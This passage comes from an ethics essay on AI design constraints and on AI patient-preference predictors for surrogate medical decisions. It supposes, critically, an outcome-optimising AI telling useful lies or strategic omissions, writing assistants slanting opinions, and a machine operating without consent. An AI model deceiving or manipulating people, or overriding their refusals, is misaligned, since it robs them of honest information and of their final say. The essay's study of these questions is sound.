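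Kazeev and Phan bar their system from deceiving people because a system that optimised only for outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. Inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep taking it. Overpraise keeps a runner training for a marathon, and leaving out certain facts persuades someone to drop a doomed business plan. The runner's idealised self might well approve of the overpraise. If so, a system that followed her extrapolated wishes would deceive her, but Kazeev and Phan's system would not. Their system could still choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, as an honest doctor does.

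Honesty helps protect a person's final say, because someone who decides on the basis of a lie has only part of it. Berlin also thought that deceiving people for their own benefit treats their purposes as less important than the deceiver's. But honesty is not complete protection, since writing assistants have shifted people's opinions through slanted suggestions alone. Kazeev and Phan count strategically incomplete statements as dishonest, but a strategic omission is often hard to tell from a tactful choice of emphasis.

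None of their constraints directly requires consent. A machine could tell Nora the truth about the operation, including that it would operate whether or not she agreed, and then operate. The lawfulness constraint would stop it wherever the law requires her consent, but her final say would then depend on the law and not on the machine's design.

The constraints' own authority is also open to question. Kazeev and Phan say the constraints express what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want, which sounds like a short extrapolation. They also argue that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help with almost any goal. That supports honesty in general, but it is a weaker argument against the particular lie that would get the runner through her marathon. Someone has to decide that the constraint holds even then. Yudkowsky declined to make that kind of decision, and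 wrote that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Kazeev and Phan would address such mistakes by publishing the constraints with reasons and letting the people affected challenge them.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Hospitals already act on predictions of what people would want. When a patient cannot decide, a relative or other surrogate often has to choose as the patient would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers about treatment, mostly in hypothetical situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

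Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping surrogates with a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from the known preferences of similar people. Critics replied that even an accurate estimate would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would rely on other people's preferences and might have nothing to do with her own reasons.

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version to meet this criticism. They would further train a language model on material from the individual patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions, medical records and writing. They argue that this is technically feasible, and that the predictions could be more accurate and reflect more of her own values. Enoch's distinction supports them to some extent, because evidence about the patient's commitments is the right kind of evidence if the aim is to avoid treatment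 that would be alien to her.

It is less certain that a personalised model would predict better, since digital twins built from hours of people's own answers were hardly more accurate than models given a few demographic facts. Past medical decisions may be better evidence than survey answers. Researchers could test this by asking patients who can still speak which treatments they would want, and comparing their answers with predictions from a surrogate, a population-based model and a personalised model.

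A patient's writing may also be out of date, or may show how she wanted to appear. A healthy woman who wrote that she would rather die than use a wheelchair might have changed her mind after a month in one. Surrogates also rely on old remarks, and they have their own fears and hopes, but a daughter may remember that her mother was joking when she made a remark.

A harder objection is that it is unclear what the model should predict. Enoch describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as committed to his faith as anyone, but who would give in and ask for blood if he faced death. If he is unconscious, his deep commitments count against a transfusion, but his predicted answer counts in favour of it. Enoch is unsure which should take priority and suspects that both matter. A perfectly accurate predictor of his answer would recommend the transfusion. A model trained mainly on his religious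 writing might recommend against it, so whoever selected the training material could decide the question without realising they had done so.

These doubts are a reason for the model to advise the surrogate and not replace her. Suppose, for illustration, that a daughter acting as surrogate predicts her mother's yes-or-no choices correctly about 68% of the time, a model does so about 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree 59% of the time, and when they agreed they would be right about 86% of the time. When they disagreed, the model would be right only about 59% of the time. The daughter could therefore be reassured when the model agreed with her, and would have reason to look again at what her mother had said when it didn't. If both relied on the same old letters, their errors would not be independent, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were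 right.

### Patients who object

Unlike someone who objects, an unconscious patient is not making a decision that anybody can obey or overrule. Somebody else has to choose for her, and withholding treatment is also a choice. Using a prediction doesn't take away any choice she could have made at that moment. But if she left clear instructions while able to decide, those are an actual decision, and a model's guess about what she would have said is a poor reason to set them aside.

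If Nora refuses an operation, her surgeon does not have her permission, however accurately a model predicts that she would accept it if she were better informed. He could reasonably tell her about the prediction, as he might tell her that most patients in her position are glad they went ahead. A hospital with a good predictor might be tempted to use it on patients who can speak for themselves, and a confident prediction could make a refusal like Nora's look like a temporary error.

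Some patients fall between these cases. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that a machine extrapolating only the individual wishes of infants, or of people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, might find that they lacked the complexity to want to be rescued, as most other people would define rescue. A personalised predictor avoids this by using what the patient wrote or decided earlier, but its predictions then reflect the wishes of the earlier person. A man with advanced dementia may enjoy his days although he once wrote that he would refuse antibiotics in that condition. Another may push away a nurse bringing a treatment he once said he would want.

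The second man may no longer be able to make the kind of decision Nora makes, so his resistance need not settle the matter. Still, the nurse would have to hold him down. His earlier wishes might justify doing that, but his relatives should not tell themselves that he has agreed to it.
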